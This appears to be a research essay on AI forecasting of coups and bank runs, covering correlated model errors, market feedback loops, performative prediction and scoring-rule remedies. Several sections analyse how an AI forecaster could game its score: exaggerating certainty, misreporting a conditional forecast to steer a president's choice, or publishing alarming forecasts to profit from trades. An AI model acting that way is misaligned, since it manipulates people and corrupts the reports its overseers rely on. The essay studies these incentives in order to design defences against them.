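The best-known automated conflict warnings come from an older kind of AI than language models. ViEWS, a research project, combines machine-learning models trained on records of past violence and data about governments to forecast violence in areas within countries. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) still described the use of language models for conflict forecasting as underexplored.

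Language models now produce public election forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) links to one by the company Preseen on whether Abdul El-Sayed would win the Senate election in Michigan. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, also describes its system reading election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude trail the specialised systems in accuracy by about six months. The estimate does not cover how many people ask a chatbot who will win an election, or act on its answer.

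Other AI systems trade on their forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of one start-up says its system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders have good reason to advertise their successes, and a trading profit does not measure skill at political questions.

AI products can also carry forecasts made by people. In November 2025 Google announced that it would show odds from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi in Search and Finance. cryptonewz's *Google Brings Prediction Markets Polymarket and Kalshi to Its Search and Finance* (2025) reports that the display would start with US elections and the chance of a recession. ForkLog's *Google to Integrate Polymarket and Kalshi Data into Search* describes the display as part of an AI-driven update in which people type a question and see the odds. People who never visit a prediction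 market can therefore see its odds while looking for news.

### Forecasts for every country and every reader

Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville says an AI system can do a week's worth of a human forecaster's research in half an hour. AI systems could therefore produce forecasts for small countries that traders ignore, as often as anyone wanted.

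Daily AI forecasts would probably produce more false alarms. A daily coup forecast for each of 170 countries would mean about 62,000 forecasts a year. If one in a thousand rose sharply because the system misread a news story, there would be about 62 false alarms a year, compared with a handful of real coup attempts. Most would pass unnoticed, but officers in an already restless army might notice one about their own country.

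AI systems could also tailor a forecast to each reader. An officer might ask about a particular garrison, and a depositor about a particular bank. Separate answers would not by themselves create common knowledge, but officers who knew that their colleagues were asking the same model could each guess what the others had been told. In laboratory games run by Fehr and colleagues, private signals that nearly always agreed had some of the influence of a public one. No one has shown this happening in an army, and a cautious plotter would hesitate to ask a company's chatbot about a garrison.

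### A hundred copies of one forecast

Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy only if their errors differ. If 100 forecasters are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, some forecasts will be too high and others too low, so most of the error cancels out. The average is typically wrong by 10/√100, or 1 point. If all 100 forecasters repeat one AI model's answer, the average is still typically wrong by 10 points.

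Real forecasters fall between these extremes. If each error has a typical size σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average of *n* forecasts is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging 100 forecasts reduces a 10-point error only to about 8.8 points. A correlation of 0.2, within the human range, would reduce it to about 4.6 points, still well above the 1 point that would remain if the errors were independent.

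The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share mistaken beliefs. Spiro subtracts the actual outcome from each forecast, so when an event surprises every forecaster, all their errors go in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The models were also old by 2026 standards and had no access to news.

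Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, tested newer models on 113 questions, with access to news. The forecasts of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were very similar, while those of Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed from these. The best combination of five forecasts used four different models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok 4 was only third best on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers report no margins of error, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

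More accurate AI models may still share the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents traded in a simulated market and were all right or all wrong more often than independent forecasters would be. The main model in that experiment was a small one from 2024.

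There is less evidence that people have adopted the models' errors. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the answers the models later gave, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. Any further movement towards the models' answers was too small to detect, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters, who may be less inclined than most people to copy a chatbot.

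An error shared by many forecasts could affect a political crisis more than a large error in a single forecast. If 20 news sites use the same AI model to assess the risk of a coup, and the model wrongly classifies a troop movement as preparation for a coup, an officer will see 20 apparently independent warnings. If each site had asked a different analyst and one had been badly wrong, readers could have seen that the others disagreed. This is an inference from the evidence on correlated errors, and there is no known case in which a shared error of this kind has set off a crisis.

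### Models that read markets and traders who read models

AI forecasters rely heavily on market prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the company Vaticinus, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added almost no information to the price of an actively traded market. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added far more. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from bots so that the bots can't copy them.

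Traders use AI in turn. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) notes that developers have begun to apply language models to prediction markets, and the profits that Alexander's founders describe come from such trading. Both halves of a feedback loop therefore exist, since models draw on market prices and also influence them through trading.

Suppose a false rumour raises the price of a coup contract by 10 points. Models that follow 80% of any change in price raise their forecasts by 8 points. If traders treat half of that rise as news, the price goes up by another 4 points, the models raise their forecasts by another 3.2, and so on. The price ends up about 17 points higher instead of 10. Traders who realised that the models were repeating the market price would ignore them, and the extra rise would disappear.

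Nobody appears to have measured this loop in a political market. It would probably be strongest in a small market on a coup, where few informed traders could correct a mistake. The loop could also run more slowly through training data, since a news article that quotes an AI forecast could later lead another model trained on it to treat the forecast as correct. Fybish and Susnjak describe research on loops in which a model's predictions become inputs for its later predictions, and warn that the effects may not appear until the model has been in use for some time.

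### AI-made rumours about banks

The most direct evidence on how AI might spread a self-fulfilling prediction concerns banks. In February 2025 the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of AI-made rumours that customers' money was unsafe. According to Tech Monitor, they polled 500 people in the UK. After seeing the material, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely.

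The study also estimated that £10 spent on social media advertisements could move as much as £1 million in deposits. It assumed that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw an average balance of £8,267, or about £3.3 million altogether, and that sharing could raise this to £10.7 million. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports that the estimate also used the price of advertisements and guesses about how many people would see them.

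These totals are probably far too high. Few people who scroll past an advertisement give it as much attention as a survey participant would, and many people do not do what they say in surveys they will do. If people followed through on their stated plans to withdraw money as rarely as the Hong Kong students did on their plans to march, the 405 withdrawals would fall to about 70. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classifies the threat as a hazard because no run had occurred.

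AI's clearest contribution is to make rumours easier to spread. In one test, researchers used AI to generate 1,000 tweets in under a minute. A plotter could use it to fill social media with reports that a garrison had changed sides. Such rumours might work better on the savers and investors who react to a coup than on the soldiers who would carry it out, because an officer can telephone a colleague to check a report, while most depositors cannot inspect a bank's accounts.

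### Whether people act on AI predictions

People often ignore a prediction they know came from AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21, and then saw an AI system's recommendation. They left their estimates unchanged in 78.6% of rounds. Participants were right 62% of the time before seeing the recommendation and 66% afterwards, while the AI system was right 76% of the time, so they would have done better to trust it more.

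Trust also adjusts slowly to experience. The 240 participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) changed their opinion of an AI system's accuracy less than the evidence justified, and those who thought it more accurate delegated more decisions to it. If readers of political forecasts behave the same way, an AI system with a good reputation could keep its influence for some time after it became unreliable.

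A prediction can influence people even when it contains no information. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. In one study, 42% to 45% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI system had made the prediction, compared with about 15% when a random device had filled the box.

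In another experiment, the supposed AI system gave each participant the same prediction for five rounds. The predictions' accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because participants changed their behaviour.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a self-fulfilling AI forecast, but it differs greatly from a political crisis. The predictions concerned each participant's own choice, with a few dollars at stake, whereas a coup forecast concerns what thousands of other people will do. Predictions from human experts also had more effect than those from AI. In hypothetical scenarios about jobs and mobile phone offers, participants gave up the sure benefit in 37% of answers when a human expert had made the prediction, 27% when AI had, and 11% when there was no prediction. An AI coup forecast might therefore influence officers less than the same figure from a respected analyst.

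### Dilution and prevention

By making forecasts easy to produce, AI might make political crises less sensitive to any one prediction. If only one research group publishes a forecast, and it gives a 40% chance of a coup, officers have nothing to compare it with. If 19 other forecasters each give 5%, the average of all 20 is under 7%, and the 40% looks like a mistake. This protection disappears if the forecasters all use the same model or copy the same prediction market.

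Better forecasts could also help people prevent a crisis. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the developers told the assistant to be overconfident. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to decision makers, who need to know why an event is likely and what would change the odds. An AI system can answer such questions quickly, even for governments and activists who cannot afford a team of experts.

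The most useful question for preventing a coup is how much a particular step, such as paying the soldiers, would reduce the risk. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters. Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead. Governments already in trouble tend to pay their soldiers late, so late pay may accompany coups without causing them.

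The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI systems can tell causes from coincidences. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real coup. Better answers also help only if someone acts on them, and the director of the organisation that ran CoupCast doubted that its forecasts had much effect on policy.

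## Incentives of an AI forecaster whose forecast affects the outcome

Developers usually train and judge AI forecasters by how closely the forecasts match what happens. Predicting accurately is the only way to earn a good score unless people act on the forecasts, in which case a forecaster can also improve its score by making events easier to predict.

### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 40% forecast of a coup scores 0.36 if the coup happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true probability is *q* and nobody reacts to the forecast *p*, the expected loss is

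*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), so it minimizes its expected loss by setting its forecast *p* equal to the true chance *q*. When the true chance is 40%, an honest forecast has an average loss of 0.24, while forecasts of 30% and 50% each have an average loss of 0.25. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score as long as the forecast does not affect the event.

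When people do react, the true probability becomes *R*(*p*), and the expected loss becomes

*R*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *R*(*p*))*p*² = *p*² + *R*(*p*)(1 − 2*p*).

For the cautious president, whose response function is *R*(*p*) = 0.4 − 0.5*p*, this works out to 2*p*² − 1.3*p* + 0.4. Its slope, 4*p* − 1.3, is zero at *p* = 32.5%.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a coup | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
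| 20% | 30% | 0.220 |
| 26.7% | 26.7% | 0.196 |
| 32.5% | 23.75% | 0.189 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.200 |

The same calculation for any smooth response shows that the best-scoring forecast, unless it is 0% or 100%, satisfies

*p* − *R*(*p*) = *R*′(*p*)(*p* − ½),

where *R*′ is the slope of the response. The forecast misses by that slope multiplied by its distance from 50%. Here the slope is −0.5 and the distance is −17.5 points, so the forecast is 8.75 points too high. If people's reactions make forecasts defeat themselves, the best-scoring forecast is closer to 50% than the truth. If their reactions make forecasts fulfil themselves, it is further away.

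The S-shaped response is self-fulfilling in this way. Its self-consistent forecasts of 5.9% and 94.1% each lose 0.056. A forecaster can reduce the loss to 0.049 by publishing either 1.4%, which leads to a 5.1% chance of a coup, or 98.6%, which leads to a 94.9% chance. A forecaster that cared only about its score would exaggerate its certainty and have no reason to prefer calm to a coup.

That tie exists only because the S-shaped curve is symmetrical. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives an example in which a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability of a run after publication. Under the paper's formula, however, the AI system gets its lowest expected Brier loss, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which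 makes one 94.6% likely. The best forecast on the calm side is about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078. An AI system that chose its forecasts purely to minimise its expected loss would therefore announce a certain run and probably cause one.

### Changing the scoring rule

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues then studied how much better rules could help in general. For an event that either happens or doesn't, they found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast.

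These rules work by making the penalty for an error rise exponentially along the probability scale. Suppose each one-point change in the published forecast moves the true chance by half a point, and the designer wants an error of at most one point. The exponential rule must then penalize a small mistake near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance. An AI system trained this way might forecast well in one part of the scale and badly in another.

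Under such a rule, the forecaster does best with either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, depending on which way the penalties rise, so a designer could choose the version that favours 5.9% over 94.1%. But the guarantee fails if there are three or more possible outcomes, as in a coup forecast that distinguishes between no attempt, a failed attempt and a successful one.

Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring forecasters on an estimate of the gap between the forecast, *p*, and the probability it produced, *R*(*p*), instead of the gap between the forecast and a single outcome. With two independent outcomes of the same forecast, *y*₁ and *y*₂, the product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) estimates the square of this gap, because its average is (*p* − *R*(*p*))². Making an event more predictable then does not improve a forecaster's score. But a country has only one outcome for each forecast,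 so forecasters would need a second country that received the same forecast and whose army reacted in the same way. Even then, forecasts of 5.9% and 94.1% would both receive perfect scores.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody sees

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring an AI oracle, a system that only answers questions, on just those answers that could not have influenced the outcome. A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. On all other occasions people read the answer, but it earns no score. The oracle therefore does best by always giving the probability that would be right if nobody saw the answer.

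In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company's profit was fixed if nobody saw the prediction. If investors saw it, the profit became 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, but the predictions investors saw remained too low because its training did not reward it for allowing for their reactions.

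The same would happen with the cautious president, whose precautions would halve the risk after the oracle published 40%. People may want a warning to have this effect. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks, where a good answer leads people to prevent what it predicts. But an investor who took the 40% literally would overestimate the danger.

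Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone reading the answer already knows its premise is false. This objection matters less to a president who wants to know the risk of doing nothing than to a depositor who wants to know what will happen now.

The design also needs many hidden forecasts. If forecasters withheld one coup forecast in ten and the world had three or four attempts a year, they could score a hidden forecast against an actual attempt about once every three years. These forecasts have to be hidden from governments as well as the public. If a president gets a private copy and replaces a commander, the forecast has influenced the outcome it will be scored on.

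### Making forecasters compete

Conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each policy, offer the forecaster a new way to influence which policy the president chooses. Suppose that paying soldiers' overdue wages would reduce the chance of a coup to 10%, and arresting a group of popular officers would raise it to 95%. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the president pays the wages and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.09. If the forecaster instead puts the risk after paying wages at 97%, the president chooses the arrests. Nobody can check the 97% because the wages go unpaid. The forecaster is scored only on the forecast for arrests, which is accurate, so the expected loss falls to 0.0475.

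Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove a single forecaster's incentive to steer events toward an easily predicted outcome if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, showed that using two or more forecasters can remove this incentive if each receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals. An easily predicted outcome improves everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains by bringing it about.

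In the coup example, suppose a rival honestly reports a 10% chance of a coup if the president pays the wages and 95% if the president orders arrests. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the president believes the lower forecast for each option and picks the option with the lower risk. The president therefore pays the wages, and the forecaster who said 97% for that option has an expected loss of 0.847, against 0.09 for the rival. A forecaster who made arrests look safe would also do worse than the rival, because the president would choose arrests and the rival's forecast would be far more accurate.

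In a toy world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, Hudson compared models trained on their own accuracy with models trained to compete. Models trained on their own accuracy became very good at predicting the outcome of whichever action the decision maker took, partly by steering that choice. Their forecasts across all eight actions became much worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With models trained to compete, both the forecasts across all actions and the decision maker's results improved. Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned it, and it worked best when the competing forecasts differed.

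The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same facts. A forecaster that knew much more than its rivals about what would happen after arrests could gain by steering the president towards ordering arrests, because its advantage would be largest there. If the forecasters shared a mistaken belief, as AI models often do, competition would not correct it. Forecasts for options that nobody takes are also less reliable unless the decision maker sometimes chooses at random. Hudson shows that the random choice can be limited to options the decision maker finds acceptable, but few presidents would agree even to that in a crisis.

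### Whether trained systems learn to steer

Most published training methods give an AI forecaster no reward for influence. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model on prediction-market questions about events that had already happened, so its forecasts could not change the outcomes. In a simulation, the model's bets returned over 10%.

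In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for what happens after people read its forecasts. Developers also could not choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their errors in use, because that would favour versions that had steered events. Later outcomes could still enter the data for a new model as ordinary observations. The proposal is theoretical, and its safety proof depends on assumptions about how training works.

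Training an AI forecaster on fixed data may not be enough to keep it from steering events. Hudson notes that a model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or behave differently once it could affect the outcome. Competition between companies could also favour systems that happened to steer events. But Kehrenberg and colleagues note that ordinary retraining tends to settle on a stable model, which may not be the one with the lowest loss.

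Training on live questions is becoming more common, partly because a model cannot look up an answer that doesn't exist yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) select about 500 questions each evening, have a model search the web and make forecasts, and update it with the next day's outcomes. Three open-source models became more accurate and better calibrated. One sample question is about the highest temperature in Dallas, which no forecast can change. But if a company published a model's forecasts of bank runs and trained it on the results in the same way, the model could improve its score by influencing depositors.

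Whether an AI forecaster would learn to steer outcomes depends on which forecasts its training compares. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that makes four attempts at each question. If a developer published one of four such forecasts and compared the four with each other, steering would earn no advantage, because all four would be scored against the same outcome. Comparing forecasts across different countries or days could reward steering, because each published forecast might have changed its own outcome.

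Even then, a model would learn slowly from coups alone. With the cautious president, raising the forecast from 26.7% to 32.5% improves the average score by only 0.007. Individual scores vary far more than that, so detecting the difference reliably would take about 11,000 crises with each forecast. A model is more likely to learn steering in a field with plenty of feedback, such as online advertising or financial markets, and then apply it to politics, though nobody has shown that this kind of transfer happens.

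Small flaws in training could also matter more than the incentive to steer the outcome. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models with five proper scoring rules that in theory reward honesty equally. The models differed in calibration and the kinds of errors they made. The one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated.

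The strongest evidence that AI systems learn to influence the outcomes that determine their rewards comes from simulated markets. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which an agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) describes training an agent to manipulate a price directly, and warns that an agent trained for trading profit might learn to do so without its developers intending it.

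Rewarding an AI forecaster for trading profit creates a different danger from rewarding it for a good Brier score, because a trader can profit from a price change without the event happening. An AI system that both traded coup contracts and published forecasts could buy at 5 cents, publish an alarming forecast and sell at 15 cents. Its profit would not depend on being right, and the government might arrest a dozen officers in response to the forecast.

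Experiments with language models give less direct evidence. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to act in line with its own explanations of its behaviour. An outside predictor that had not seen the explanations then guessed the model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0%. Training only the explanations left the figure almost unchanged, at 73.2%. So a model can change its behaviour to match a description of itself, though here the training pushed it to do so. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model to explain itself and found no such shift, as the model's behaviour did not become easier to learn. Both experiments concern a model's own behaviour, which it can control much more than it can control what an army does.

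Telling a model that someone will grade it is probably not enough to make it steer the outcome it forecasts. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that statements such as "you are graded on accuracy" made no difference in the four tasks where the researchers tried them, unless the rewards also changed. The tasks did not involve public forecasts, but the result suggests that developers should worry more about how they train a forecasting model than about how they describe its job.

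### Applying the remedies to a coup forecast

Forecasts of what would happen under a given policy are most useful when the policy is specific. "Take precautions" could mean paying soldiers or arresting them, so a forecaster could still influence which the president chose. Competing forecasters would remove the reward for misreporting the risks, but a public forecast would still reach officers and depositors as well as the president. The method therefore suits a private briefing on a few clear options better than a public forecast.

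If every forecast were withheld until its period ended, none could serve as a warning, so the system's operators might withhold and score only a sample, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design. The sample would have to be random, because publishing all the most alarming forecasts would leave the system untested on the cases that matter most. Each forecast's score must also depend only on that forecast's own period. If the system were rewarded for its accuracy over several months, it could gain by publishing a forecast now that made later coups easier to predict.

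Forecasters could also state how they expect publication to change the risk. For the cautious president, they might announce a 40% risk without publication and a 26.7% risk with it. But the second figure is right only if the president responds to it. A president who responds to the 40% figure instead will take stronger precautions and lower the risk to 20%. Forecasters would have to learn which figure people act on. They could check the two figures only in different cases, using sealed forecasts for the first and published forecasts for the second.

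Such a statement would be dangerous if the response to the forecast were S-shaped. Announcing that a forecast of 5.9% would keep the country calm and one of 94.1% would bring a coup would show every officer that the outcome depends on what the others expect. It would be safer to give that information privately to whoever decides what to publish. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice between self-consistent forecasts to separate software that follows explicit rules people can inspect.

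Heitzig would rather not let an AI system choose the forecast, since it might learn to exploit any discretion it had. His oracle reports a range instead. One version assumes that higher forecasts never lower the risk, and its range runs from the probability without any forecast to the probability reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast for its own effect. If the S-shaped country had a 40% risk without a forecast, this oracle would report 5.9% to 40%. Another version includes every self-consistent forecast and would report at least 5.9% to 94.1%, a range too wide to be much help to a worried depositor. A rule that always selects the lowest self-consistent forecast would be easier to read and would favour the calmer outcome, but forecasters could follow it only if they knew how people would respond to each figure.
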